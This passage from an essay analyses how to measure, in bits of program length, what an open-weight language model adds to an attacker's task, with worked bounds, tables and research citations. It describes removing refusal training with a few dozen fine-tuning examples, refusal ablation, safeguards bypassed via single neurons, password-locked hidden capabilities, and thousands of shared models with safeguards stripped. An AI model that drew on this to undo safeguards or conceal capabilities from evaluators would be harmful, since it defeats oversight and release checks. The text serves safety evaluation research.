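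Pretraining makes high scores possible. With random weights, no program tested got Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. Post-training then lets much shorter programs reach high scores. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits gave the post-trained models almost no further benefit, even though post-training had raised SmolLM3's best maths score from 58.4% to 82.8%.

That comparison favours post-training in two ways. The post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and for the instruction test, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say could explain part of the effect. They ran the comparison on two more tasks to isolate this influence, but did not estimate how much of the effect remains without it. The post-trained models had also been through an intermediate stage of training, which for SmolLM3 covered 3.2 trillion tokens, so post-training itself may not account for the whole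 change.

The 10,000 bits are also in addition to the data the developer has already used, which for SmolLM3's post-training was about 150 gigabytes. A developer is unlikely to train a model on an unsafe task on purpose, so the drop in program length may be smaller for such tasks. Training on related skills could still cause a drop, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's strength at hacking suggests. The safest course is to measure the exact version the developer plans to publish, along with the base model if it will also be released.

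### How far a better method can lower the estimate

Finding a shorter program for a task lowers the upper limit on its complexity. In February 2026, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues greatly lowered one such limit in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits (26 bytes) at 16 bits each. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size, has about 3 million numbers and takes up 48 million bits.

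Their method, TinyLoRA, gets most of what it needs from the model. Any weight matrix W splits into a ranked list of simple patterns, and TinyLoRA keeps the strongest of these, usually the top two. It then adds a mixture of them back to the matrix:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the patterns, and anyone with the model can recompute them. The matrices P₁ to P_u are random and never change, so a program can regenerate them from a short seed. Training adjusts only the strengths v₁ to v_u, and every matrix in the network can share the same strengths. If they do and u is 13, a program has to store only 13 numbers and a script. The script would be many times longer than the numbers, so training fewer numbers would barely shorten the program.

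Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct final answers. When they trained the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions, accuracy reached only 83%. They attribute this to imitation making a model learn every token of a solution, including details that don't affect the answer, whereas a reward carries at most one bit per attempt, which indicates whether the answer was right. Tan and colleagues found some support for this explanation. When they trained an adapter on three-digit addition to the same accuracy by both methods, imitation stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. In a related test, they planted two-digit secrets in the training data. Imitation stored 92% of the secret bits and reinforcement learning stored none, because the model hardly ever produced a secret by chance and so never earned a reward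 for one. Reinforcement learning may therefore need only a very small update to bring out a skill, but it is badly suited to teaching facts that the model would never guess.

The result is less dramatic than it looks, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through post-training. Elsewhere, the paper gives its starting score on GSM8K as 88.2% rather than 76%, which would make the gain less than four points. The averages over six maths tests are more convincing. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when 13 numbers were trained and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% when every weight was trained. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement from training every weight.

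Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that the update changed its style, such as by making its answers longer. They tested only maths and did not repeat the experiment on Olmo3 or SmolLM3, so their results do not justify replacing the figures for those models with 208 bits.

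*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) changed the estimates again by keeping the TinyLoRA adapter but replacing reinforcement learning with a different search. The search fits a statistical model that predicts the score from the values of the trained numbers, then uses it to choose which values to try next. With two trained numbers, this beat reinforcement learning by 4.9 points on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B, but the difference was at most 0.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Both methods produce an update of the same length, so the whole gain on Qwen came from finding better values for the two numbers.

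*BoostLoRA* (2026) describes a method that trains a series of TinyLoRA adapters, each on the problems the model still gets wrong. The method scored 89.1% on GSM8K, compared with 87.2% for the best single TinyLoRA adapter and 87.0% for retraining all 3 billion weights. Both the best score and the program length needed to reach it had therefore changed.

### One unit for prompts, data and weights

Counting tokens accounts for the length of training examples, but it gives text the model could have generated itself the same weight as text that contains something new. Measuring in bits distinguishes the two, because the number of bits needed to encode each token depends on how well the model predicts it.

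Counting trained parameters has similar problems. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of it takes thousands to tens of thousands. Because the parameters are chosen at random, a program can regenerate the choice from a seed instead of listing them. If someone had picked the best 100 weights out of 8 billion, the program would have to identify each one, which takes about 33 bits, twice as many as storing its new 16-bit value. A parameter count would not include those extra bits.

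How much information a parameter can store also depends on where it is in the model. Tan and colleagues compared adapters with about 37,000 trained parameters each, placed in different parts of the same small model. Adapters in the layers that process each position separately stored 3.06 bits per parameter, compared with 2.03 for those in the attention layers, which combine information across positions. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the gap was more than fourfold.

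Counting bits can also help distinguish bringing out a skill the model already has from teaching it a new one. Donoway and colleagues define excess description length as the number of bits needed to send the training answers, minus the number needed to send as many new answers with the finished model. Suppose Alice uses 300 bits to send 100 answers, and the trained model then needs one bit for each new answer. The excess is 300 − 100 = 200 bits, which is roughly how much the model has learned that carries over to new questions. If the answers were coin tosses, she would use about 100 bits, and the model would still need one bit for each new toss, so the excess would be close to zero however many answers she sent. A program's length would include the bits for all the random answers, which is one reason to search for shorter programs before trusting a long one.

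*Bits That Count* applies this measure to arithmetic, reading, science questions and other tasks. When a model already had a skill, bringing it out took orders of magnitude less information than teaching the skill to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked this difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. The measure gives developers another way to check whether unlearning or data filtering has worked.

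Program length applies more widely because it also covers attacks that involve no training. For refusal ablation, for example, the length would include only the script that edits the weights and any requests needed to find the pattern to suppress.

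## How much a model contributes to a task, and what can be proved about it

The number of bits an attacker must add to a model is the conditional task complexity, C(T_δ | θ). To find how much the model itself contributes, Vergara-Browne and colleagues subtract this from C(T_δ), the complexity without the model, and call the difference the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

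Suppose a task takes 80 billion bits (10 gigabytes) without a model and 800 million bits (100 megabytes) with one. The model would be laborious to adapt, because an attacker would have to add more than 600 times as many bits as it took to bring Olmo3-32B close to its best maths score. But the model would still supply 79.2 billion bits, or 99% of what the task requires.

The two quantities can combine in four ways:

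| | Model saves few bits | Model saves many bits |
|---|---|---|
| Few bits to add | Printing a fixed greeting in Fortran, which is easy without any model | Writing Fortran programs with the model that knows the language but refuses |
| Many bits to add | Writing Fortran programs with an untrained model, whose weights are random | The task that takes 10 gigabytes alone and 100 megabytes with the model |

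A developer could show that an attacker has to add a lot (low accessibility) and still be wrong to infer that the model contributes little (low model information), as the bottom right-hand corner of the table shows. Ease of access depends on the bits still to be added, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues invite this confusion when they offer I as a measure of how easily people can access unsafe capabilities.

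There is also no natural cut-off below which a value counts as low. If a model reduced the 80 billion bits by 1%, it would still save 100 megabytes, enough to hold the text of more than a hundred long books.

### From few bits saved to no uplift

To get from a low I to the conclusion that release gives attackers no uplift, a developer needs four premises, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not spell out:

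1. The measured value of I is close to the true value.
2. A model that saves an attacker few bits also saves little time, money and skill.
3. The comparison is with what attackers already have.
4. The task and the target score stand for the harm that the developer wants to prevent.

Any of these could be false while the others hold. A short program can be hard to find, attackers can already download other models, and a benchmark score can be a poor guide to real harm. But an evaluator first needs a reliable value for I, which is hard to obtain.

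### The smallest and largest possible values

A program can ignore a model's weights, so access to the model can lengthen the shortest program for a task only by the few instructions needed to ignore them. I therefore cannot fall below zero by more than the length of those instructions.

There is an upper limit too. Anyone can turn a program that uses a model into a self-contained one by packing a compressed copy of the weights into it. If K(θ) is the length of the shortest program that prints the weights, then:

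C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + K(θ) + constant

Rearranging this shows that I is at most K(θ) plus the constant. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove both limits. They do not state a third, but it follows from their definition. Since no program has a negative length, a model can never save more bits than the task needed in the first place. Leaving out the constants:

0 ≤ I(T_δ; θ) ≤ the smaller of C(T_δ) and K(θ)

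The size of any compressed copy of a model's weights gives an upper limit on K(θ). When Vergara-Browne and colleagues compressed their three models with zip, the files shrank by about a fifth. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights of 16 bits each, that lowers the limit from 48 billion bits to about 38 billion.

Better compression would lower the upper limit further, but only by a limited amount if the model has used its full capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained models on datasets of different sizes and found that they could memorise at most 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight. A model of 3 billion weights that had memorised that much random data would hold nearly 11 billion bits, and no compression could make its file smaller than that. The upper limit for a model of useful size is therefore likely to be in the gigabytes, which is enough to hold a great deal of dangerous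 knowledge.

### Why experiments cannot pin the value down

No procedure can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a short proof. It is related to an old puzzle about "the smallest number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words", which is contradictory because the phrase itself defines the number in twelve words.

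No tool can compute the complexity of every string. Suppose one existed and took up 100,000 bits. Someone could then write a program that goes through all strings in order, uses the tool to find the first one with a complexity above one million bits, and prints it. The program would consist of the tool, a few instructions and the number one million, which takes about 41 bits to store. It would be only slightly longer than 100,000 bits, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a longer tool if one million is replaced with a larger number, because the space needed to store a number grows much more slowly than the number itself.

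The result also applies to tasks. If a task has only one input and only one exact string scores full marks, the task's complexity is that of the string. A method that worked for every task would therefore work for every string.

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a computer can still approach the true complexity from above by running more and more programs side by side and lowering its estimate whenever a shorter one produces the right output. But some programs never stop, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow, so nobody can know in general whether the estimate will fall further. A limit on running time would solve this in principle, because an evaluator could then try every program up to a given length. In practice there are far too many to try. The program that raised Olmo3-32B's maths score was 4,358 bits long, and there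 are more than 10^1,311 programs of that length.

Experiments therefore give only upper limits on C(T_δ) and C(T_δ | θ), and subtracting one upper limit from another gives no limit of any kind on I:

measured I = true I + excess length of the best program found without the model − excess length of the best program found with it

Here are two invented cases, in bits:

| | Evaluator misses a good prompt | Evaluator misses a short program that needs no model |
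|---|---|---|
| True length without the model | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| True length with the model | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| True I | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Best program found without the model | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Best program found with the model | 950,000 | 10,000 |
| Measured I | 50,000 | 990,000 |

The developer worries too much in the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column it may release a model that can do nearly all of an attacker's work, because the evaluators were not skilled enough at using the model to discover this.

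Published figures can contain both kinds of error. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got their best maths score for SmolLM3 with a 50-billion-bit program that contains a complete retrained model. With the addition of a tokeniser, the comparatively small component that splits text into tokens, the program would run without the original weights. It therefore sets roughly the same upper limit on both terms, and the measured value of I is about zero, as though pretraining had contributed nothing to the model's maths.

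Switching to a program of about 30 million bits that repeats the training would raise the measured value of I from zero to almost 50 billion, although the model and the task would not have changed. The new value could still be far too high, because somebody might find a much shorter program that needs no model.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not attempt this subtraction. They acknowledge that they cannot measure I directly, mainly because short programs for language tasks are so hard to find without a pretrained model. They base their hypothesis on C(T_δ | θ) alone, but their proposal for open-weight releases depends on I.

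Evaluators often overlook a good way of using a model, and this is the error that matters most for safety. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have brought out hidden capabilities in many models, sometimes long after release. The training method can also have a large effect. Morris and colleagues found that updates trained by imitation had to be 100 to 1,000 times larger than updates trained by reinforcement learning to reach the same performance in maths. An evaluator who tried only imitation could have overestimated the necessary update size by the same factor.

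### Two ways to show that the value is low

A developer can still prove that I is low in two situations. The first is when the model is small. If the compressed weights fit into one megabyte, the model cannot save anyone more than about 8 million bits on any task. This does not help with the leading open-weight models, which are too large. *How much do language models memorize?* cites work in which models kept much of their usefulness when stored at fewer than 2 bits per weight, but at 2 bits, a trillion-weight model would still take up 250 gigabytes.

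The second is that somebody has a short program that does the task without the model. If a self-contained program of 50,000 bits reaches the target score, no model can save more than 50,000 bits at that score. The program does not have to be the shortest possible, so uncomputability is not a problem for this proof.

A contest run by OpenAI produced a limit of this kind for a harmless task. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes how more than 1,000 participants competed to predict web text as accurately as possible, using code and model weights that together fit in 16 megabytes, or 128 million bits. Because the winning entry fit within that size, no larger model can save more than about 128 million bits at the winning score. Larger models can predict text more accurately, and the contest sets no limit for higher scores.

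If a short program can do a task without the model, the task needs few bits. The task may still be dangerous, and the model may still contain the information needed to do it. The full text of a dangerous set of instructions might take up only a few thousand bits, so a model that had memorised it would still have a low I for the task of reproducing it.

For complex tasks that involve language, the shortest known program without the model will often be another, smaller language model. A developer could train a specialised model for the task and use its compressed size as the upper limit on I. For example, if a specialised model with 100 million weights at 16 bits each reached the target score, I would be at most 1.6 billion bits. To get this reassurance for an unsafe task, the developer would have to build a small model that was good at it.

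### What random secrets can prove

Neither of these proofs gives a lower limit on program length. For random strings, a lower limit holds with high probability, as in the earlier example of 1,000 coin tosses. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* shows that at least a fraction 1 − 2^−c of n-bit strings have a complexity of at least n − c. If an evaluator tosses a coin 10,000 times, the chance that any program shorter than 9,980 bits prints the result is less than one in a million.

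Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definitions can be used to work out what random secrets could prove in three situations, although their own work does not use such secrets.

Suppose the evaluator trains a model on the 10,000 tosses and then finds a 4,000-bit program that uses the model to print them. The shortest program without the model almost certainly has at least 9,980 bits, so the model saves at least 5,980 bits. This is a lower limit on I, and finding a shorter program that uses the model could only raise it.

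Now suppose that the developer finished the model before anyone tossed the coin. The weights cannot depend on the result, so the counting argument also applies to programs that use the model. The shortest program is almost certainly between 9,980 and slightly more than 10,000 bits long, whether or not it uses the model. The evaluator can therefore conclude, without trying any attacks, that the model almost certainly shortens the program very little.

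In the third situation, which is the one that matters for unlearning, a developer trains a model on the secret and then tries to remove it. The finished weights may still depend on the secret in some unnoticed way, so the counting argument no longer gives a lower limit for programs that use the model. An evaluator who recovers the secret with a short program has shown that the unlearning failed, but failed attempts don't prove that the secret is gone, because the evaluator may have missed something. Similarly, a low recovery rate in Deeb and Roger's retraining test does not prove that facts are gone.

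These guarantees are probabilistic statements about the coin tosses. Nobody could prove that a particular long string produced by the tosses has no short description. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, explains why by adapting a theorem that Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose a fixed proof system could establish, for arbitrarily large n, that some particular string has a complexity above n. A program could then search all possible proofs, stop at the first one showing that a string has a complexity above n, and print that string. The program would need only the rules of the system and the number n, so for large n it would be much shorter than n bits, which contradicts the proof it found.

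Hasan's argument shows that a fixed system cannot prove, for every case, both that the case complies with an AI safety policy and that it has high complexity. Hasan concludes that no fixed system can verify every case in which a model complies with the policy, but this does not follow, because a system might still be able to prove compliance without proving complexity. For open-weight releases, the theorem implies only that a developer should not expect a general method for proving that a given model has no short program for an unsafe task.

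Real facts also differ from coin tosses because people can deduce some from others, so random secrets are best suited to testing an evaluator's methods. The models in *The Elicitation Game*, which have capabilities that researchers hid behind a password, could serve the same purpose. Whoever hid a capability knows a short program for it, because the program only has to supply the password. If an evaluator without the password finds only programs a thousand times longer, the gap shows how far that evaluator's estimates can be from the truth.

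### How little refusal training can change

Refusal training can lower *I* by at most about the number of bits needed to undo it. This limit follows from Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definitions, though they do not discuss refusals.

Let θ be the weights before refusal training and θ_R the weights afterwards. Suppose that a program of r bits can modify θ_R so that it does the task as well as θ. An attacker can put this program in front of the shortest program for the original model, which gives:

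C(T_δ | θ_R) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + r + constant

Subtracting both sides from C(T_δ), which does not depend on the model, gives:

I(T_δ; θ_R) ≥ I(T_δ; θ) − r − constant

The reasoning resembles a standard rule in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that applying a function to a string can raise the string's complexity by at most the function's length.

The program that undoes refusal training can be very short. Fine-tuning on 51 examples removed most refusals from several of the Llama and Qwen models described earlier. If each example took 500 bits, an invented figure, the examples would total 25,500 bits. Adding 2,832 bits for the script, the length Vergara-Browne and colleagues give for their own fine-tuning script, would make r 28,332 bits, or about 3.5 kilobytes. For the model that saves 79.2 billion bits, refusal training would then lower I by less than one part in two million.

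Studies of where refusals arise inside a model suggest that r may be smaller still. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) collects several findings that refusal depends on small parts of a network. In one, as few as 5% of the neurons accounted for over 90% of the effect, and in another, a single neuron was enough to get past the safeguards.

Donoway and colleagues offer a toy model that helps explain why so few bits can make such a difference. In it, a learner chooses between a million possible rules. One well-chosen example can rule out all but one of them, which removes about 20 bits of uncertainty, since 2^20 is roughly a million. Similarly, a refusing model already has the ability to comply, so an attacker only has to select that behaviour rather than teach it.

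The limit holds for any change to a model's weights, including unlearning. Proud and Fram found that eight examples restored at least half of the Perl ability that their most successful edit had removed. So at the restored score, the edit lowered I by at most the length of a program containing those examples. A safeguard can reduce I substantially only if undoing it takes a long program. Data filtering may meet this condition, because an attacker has to supply the missing material.

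Refusals can greatly lower a released model's score while leaving I almost unchanged, so a developer cannot use them to argue that the model contributes little to a task.

### How a short test hides a large contribution

A small benchmark can make I look low for every model. WMDP's biology section has 1,273 questions, according to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), and each has four possible answers. Identifying one answer out of four takes two bits, so the full answer key is 1,273 × 2 = 2,546 bits, or about 318 bytes.

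If an evaluator treats those questions as the whole task and asks them in a fixed order, a program can score 100% by printing the answer key. If the order is random, the program needs some extra code to recognise each question. Either way, C(T_δ) is at most a few thousand bits, and I cannot be larger than C(T_δ). Even a model that could answer any biology question would therefore appear to contribute less than about a kilobyte.

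Lower target scores reduce the limit further. A program could score 80% by storing the answers to 934 questions and giving the same letter for the other 339. It would get about a quarter of those 339 right by chance. The stored answers would take up 1,868 bits.

The measured value could be negative. The prompting script that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used takes 3,704 bits before anyone adds a prompt. If a script for reading out the answer key takes 800 bits, the whole program without the model takes 3,346 bits. Subtracting 3,704 from 3,346 gives −358 bits, which reflects only the length of the scripts.

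Vergara-Browne and colleagues use a definition of a task that doesn't count a program that memorised the test as a solution, because it would fail on new questions from the same distribution. To apply the definition properly, an evaluator has to keep the test questions from whoever writes the programs, and the task has to cover many more questions than would fit in a short file.

New questions on dangerous subjects are expensive. The first version of WMDP had 4,157 questions, according to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), and cost more than $200,000, or about $50 per question. A fixed test with four options per question would need 500,000 questions for its answer key to hold a million bits, which would cost about $25 million at the same price. Long written answers would raise the limit more cheaply, because each can hold hundreds or thousands of bits, but they are harder to mark.

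### What a study of an unsafe task would need

No study since the one by Vergara-Browne and colleagues appears to have measured program length for an unsafe task. Related studies have measured other quantities in bits. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) measures how much an attacker learns from each reply and uses this to predict how many attempts a prompt attack will take. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives a lower limit on how much information about a sensitive answer remains in a model's internal activity after unlearning. The limit stays above zero even when the model's output reveals almost nothing. This helps show that the information is still there, but it does not give the length of the program an attacker would need.

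The closest alternative is excess description length, which measures what a model learns from training examples that also applies to new ones. *Bits That Count* presents it as a tool for safety evaluations, but the tasks it lists are harmless. Unlike task complexity, excess description length can be calculated exactly from a record of the training and a test of the finished model. But Donoway and colleagues note that different training procedures can give different values for the same model and data, so a high value from one procedure does not rule out a low value from another.

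A study of an unsafe task would need evaluators to search for short programs of every kind, including prompts, stored examples, adapters and direct edits to the weights. They could first test their search on capabilities that colleagues had hidden in a model, to see how much longer their programs were than the ones already known to work. They would need to search equally hard for programs that do the task without the model, perhaps by holding a contest or training small specialised models. Both results would be upper limits, so the evaluators should report each one as well as the difference.

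Results on dangerous tasks would be hard to check. A short program that does well at such a task is itself dangerous, whether or not it uses the model, so evaluators could publish its length but not its contents. If they used harmless stand-in tasks, other researchers could verify the programs and try to shorten them, but the results would apply to the dangerous task only as far as the stand-in resembled it.

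## Short programs and cheap attacks are different things

A short program can take longer to run than anyone could wait. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition of task complexity puts no limit on running time, so a model can save an attacker almost no bits and still save them nearly all of the computation. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that saves an attacker few bits also saves them little time, money or skill.

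### A model that stores the answers

Multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but recovering them from the product is slow. Take a list of a million numbers, each 1,024 bits long and each the product of two 512-bit primes. The task is to find the smaller prime factor of any number on the list. The simplest method is trial division, which divides the number by 2, 3, 4 and so on until one of them goes in exactly. In Python, if N is the number, that takes three lines:

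```
d=2
while N%d:d+=1
print(d)
```

The program has 27 characters, including line breaks, or 216 bits. The smaller prime can be almost as large as 2^512, so the loop may take up to about 10^154 steps. A computer that tried a billion billion divisors a second would need more than 10^118 times the age of the universe to finish that many. Better factoring methods take far fewer steps, but they still need a great deal of computing for numbers this large.

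Now suppose that a model has memorised the list, and its weights W work as a table that gives the factor of each number. The program print(W[N]) does the task in 11 characters, or 88 bits. If these are the shortest programs with and without the model, then:

I = 216 − 88 = 128 bits

The model shortens the program by the equivalent of 16 characters and replaces an infeasible computation with a lookup. No model could save more than 216 bits here, however long the list, because the loop already does the task. By the test that Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose for open-weight releases, publishing this model would not make the numbers easier to factor.

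### Which tasks have this form

Trial division works because a candidate factor is easy to check. Achille and Soatto (2025) point out in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that every task with a reliable check can be solved by brute force, trying all possible answers until one passes. The program needs only a loop and the checker, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Their examples are writing code that passes a set of tests, proving a theorem with a proof checker, and finding a protein's lowest-energy shape. They note that because brute force requires no learning, classical measures of information imply that training data contribute nothing to such tasks.

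Whether a task has this form can depend on what the evaluator includes in the exercises. In the invented Fortran test, the exercises were requests in ordinary language, so a program without a model would have to understand them. Suppose the company adds to each request the tests that a correct answer must pass. A brute-force program can then ignore the request and run every possible text as Fortran code, giving each one more time on every round, until one passes the tests. If that program takes 2,000 bits, no model can save more than 2,000 bits on the task, even one that knows Fortran perfectly. The model is still as useful as before, because a 100-character solution is one of 2^800 possible texts of that length and nobody could wait for the brute-force program to find it.

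A computer can also check the answers to some hacking tasks, because an exploit either works on a test machine or fails. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on known browser flaws and that it developed a working exploit in 12% of attempts. If attempts were independent, ten would have a 72% chance of producing at least one working exploit, and the attacker could tell which one worked. But if the task supplies the browser to test against, a short brute-force program exists for this task too, so the value of I would be low for every model, however good at hacking.

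In much of biology, no short program can check whether a procedure works, because that takes laboratory materials and time. The assumption that saving few bits means saving little effort is least reliable in fields such as computer security, where software can check the answer.

### Adding running time to length

In 1973 Leonid Levin proposed a measure that counts running time as well as length. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, gives it in this form:

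Kt(z | p) = min { length(π) + log₂ time(π) }

The minimum is over all programs π that output z when given p. The same sum can score programs for the factoring task, here assuming that a lookup takes about 1,000 steps:

| Program | Length in bits | log₂ of steps | Levin's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division | 216 | 512 | 728 |
| A table of the factors, without the model | 512 million | 10 | 512 million |
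| A lookup in the model | 88 | 10 | 98 |

The model now saves 728 − 98 = 630 bits instead of 128, so the measure does account for running time. But 630 bits is still less than eighty characters of code. Levin's sum is also far lower for a loop that nobody could finish running than for a 64-megabyte table that anyone could download and use at once.

The scale counts one extra bit of program the same as a doubling of the running time. A thousandfold rise in computing therefore adds only log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, little more than one character of program text. If an attack's computing bill rose from $100 to $100,000, its score would barely change, though far fewer people could afford the attack.

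That exchange rate suits someone who has to find the program by blind search. Achille and Soatto describe a universal solver, due to Levin and Ray Solomonoff, which tries programs without knowing anything about the task. Its running time on a problem x has this limit:

T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A(x)

Here A is the best method for the task, ℓ(A) is its length in bits and T_A(x) is its running time. The logarithm of the right-hand side is Levin's sum. Every extra bit in A doubles the number of programs to try, which slows this solver as much as doubling A's running time would. Attackers have better options than this search, such as training the model or copying someone else's work.

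Achille and Soatto also prove a theorem that seems to support the link between bits and effort. The most that a universal solver can gain from training data D in finding a solution h is:

log speed-up = I(h : D)

The bits in this formula describe the solution, whereas Vergara-Browne and colleagues count how many bits shorter the program for the task becomes. The memorised table holds about 500 bits of information on each factor, enough in principle to speed up the search by a factor of 2^500, but it shortens the program by only 128 bits. The effect of even a few bits about the solution is easy to underrate, since 20 of them can make a search a million times faster.

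Pass turns Levin's idea into a measure of what a prompt is worth to a language model. The artifact z is whatever the user wants the model to produce, and the cost covers the model's written reasoning as well as its answer:

value of prompt p = pKt(z) − pKt(z | p)

For a given stretch of reasoning, the cost in bits is the improbability of the model then producing z plus the logarithm of the computing used. The measure takes the cheapest point at which to stop reasoning, and pKt is the median over many runs. When a program can verify the answer, the formula reduces to:

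value of prompt p = log₂ (median cost without p ÷ median cost with p)

If a model would typically need 2^512 tokens to factor a number, and 2^10 with the factor in its prompt, the prompt is worth 502 bits. A prompt worth 10 bits would cut the number of tokens needed about a thousandfold. Ten bits look negligible beside a program several thousand bits long, so an evaluator should convert the value back into a ratio of token counts before judging it.

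Pass tried the measure on twelve grade-school maths problems with a small reasoning model, using the first step of a correct solution as the prompt. Six of the prompts reduced the cost for easy, typical and difficult runs alike. Five of those six made the right answer less likely when the model had to reply at once, so a measure that ignored computing would have rated them as harmful.

The median is a less suitable measure for an attacker who can check answers and start again. Suppose half of all attempts need at least 10 million tokens, but one in a hundred succeeds within 1,000. An attacker who stops each attempt at 1,000 tokens will need about 100 attempts, or 100,000 tokens, which is a hundredth of the median. Achille and Soatto's measure of search time accounts for this by dividing each possible budget by the chance of success within it and taking the lowest result. Pass objects that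 the result can depend on very rare successes, so estimating it may take an impractical number of samples.

### Information that someone can use in time

Another approach sets a limit on computing and ignores programs that exceed it. Pass gives the standard version for strings, and the same limit fits Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition:

C_B(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ and P uses at most B operations }

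If B is a day's work for one computer, trial division is too slow to count. The simplest remaining program without the model stores all million factors, at up to 512 bits each. The model's contribution therefore rises from 128 bits to as much as 512 million bits. The contribution could be lower, because nobody has proved that a short, fast factoring program is impossible.

Whether a model contributes anything can depend on the choice of B. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a model that uses a trillion weights at every step needs 2 × 10^15 operations for 1,000 tokens. The weights are useless to someone with less computing than that, and someone with unlimited computing doesn't need them for any task with a checker. Real attackers fall between these extremes, where the model contributes most.

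Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the methods of prediction instead of the length of a program. They start from the example of intercepted messages in code. In classical information theory the messages reveal the enemy's plans, because unlimited computing could decrypt them, but they are of no use to a reader who can't. Xu and colleagues write V for the set of methods that someone is able to use, and define:

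H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any method f in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Y is what the person wants to predict, X is the information available, and ∅ means no information. The expression f[x](y) is the probability that the method assigns to the right answer y when given x. Decrypting a message raises I_V, although it adds no information in the classical sense.

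For the factoring task, let V contain every method that fits into a megabyte and finishes within a day. A random 512-bit prime carries about 500 bits of uncertainty. The number to be factored determines the answer, but if no fast factoring method exists, someone limited to V can get almost none of those bits from it. With the model's table as well, they can get all 500. By this measure, the model contributes about 500 bits for each number on the list.

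Usable information is more practical to estimate than program length. Xu and colleagues prove that a limited sample is enough to estimate it with a known margin of error, provided V is not too complex. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which an evaluator could use to find the questions on which a model helps most. But the result depends on which methods the evaluator includes in V. An evaluator who leaves out a method that attackers have may wrongly report that those attackers can learn nothing.

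In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) separate what a limited observer can learn as a pattern from what looks random. Among programs that run within time T and assign probabilities to data X, they take the program P* that minimises:

length(P) + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The length of P* is the epiplexity, S_T(X), and the second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). The million factors look random to someone who has the numbers on the list but not the time to factor them, so H_T is about 500 million bits and S_T is close to zero. With the memorised table, both are small. If a fast factoring program of 100,000 bits existed, S_T would be about 100,000 and H_T would fall to nearly zero even without the model. The two terms therefore distinguish a method, which would also work on new numbers, from a store of answers. A release decision would need the version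 that takes a trained model as given, which Finzi and colleagues define, but their paper concentrates on the value of datasets.

### Describing an adaptation and finding it

None of these measures fully includes the work of finding a good program. Finzi and colleagues give an example from cryptography, where a generator turns a short secret key into a long sequence that looks random. The sequence is simple by Levin's measure, because a short program containing the key prints it quickly. If the key is 128 bits long, someone without it may have to try up to 2^128 keys to find that program.

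The published estimates of task complexity have the same gap because they count only the finished program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried a range of settings for each method and kept the programs that no other program beat on both length and score. An attacker with time for one attempt would not know which settings to choose.

Suppose a team runs 500 training experiments at $40 each and finds a 4,000-bit program that restores the Fortran model's abilities. The program takes up only 500 bytes, but finding it cost $20,000. Its small size makes the attack look much easier than it is for a lone attacker starting from nothing. If the team publishes the program and 10,000 people use it, the search cost averages $2 per user, and everyone outside the team pays only for the download.

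Pass quantifies the same difference for written reasoning. A model has to produce new reasoning one token at a time, but it can read many tokens of existing reasoning at once. In the maths experiment, Pass counted each token the model writes as 32 units and each token it reads as one, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning count as 320,000 units to work out and 10,000 to reuse.

### Modified models that anyone can download

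People already share modified models on a large scale. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces how such models spread. Between January 2024 and March 2026, it found 3,471 original models without refusals and 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies. Earlier, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 modified models, downloaded an average of 15,461 times each, or about 179 million times in total.

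The counts differ because the researchers searched in different ways, and none is exact. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify what it found and did not check the results by hand. Download counts are also a poor measure of the number of users, since one person can download a model many times.

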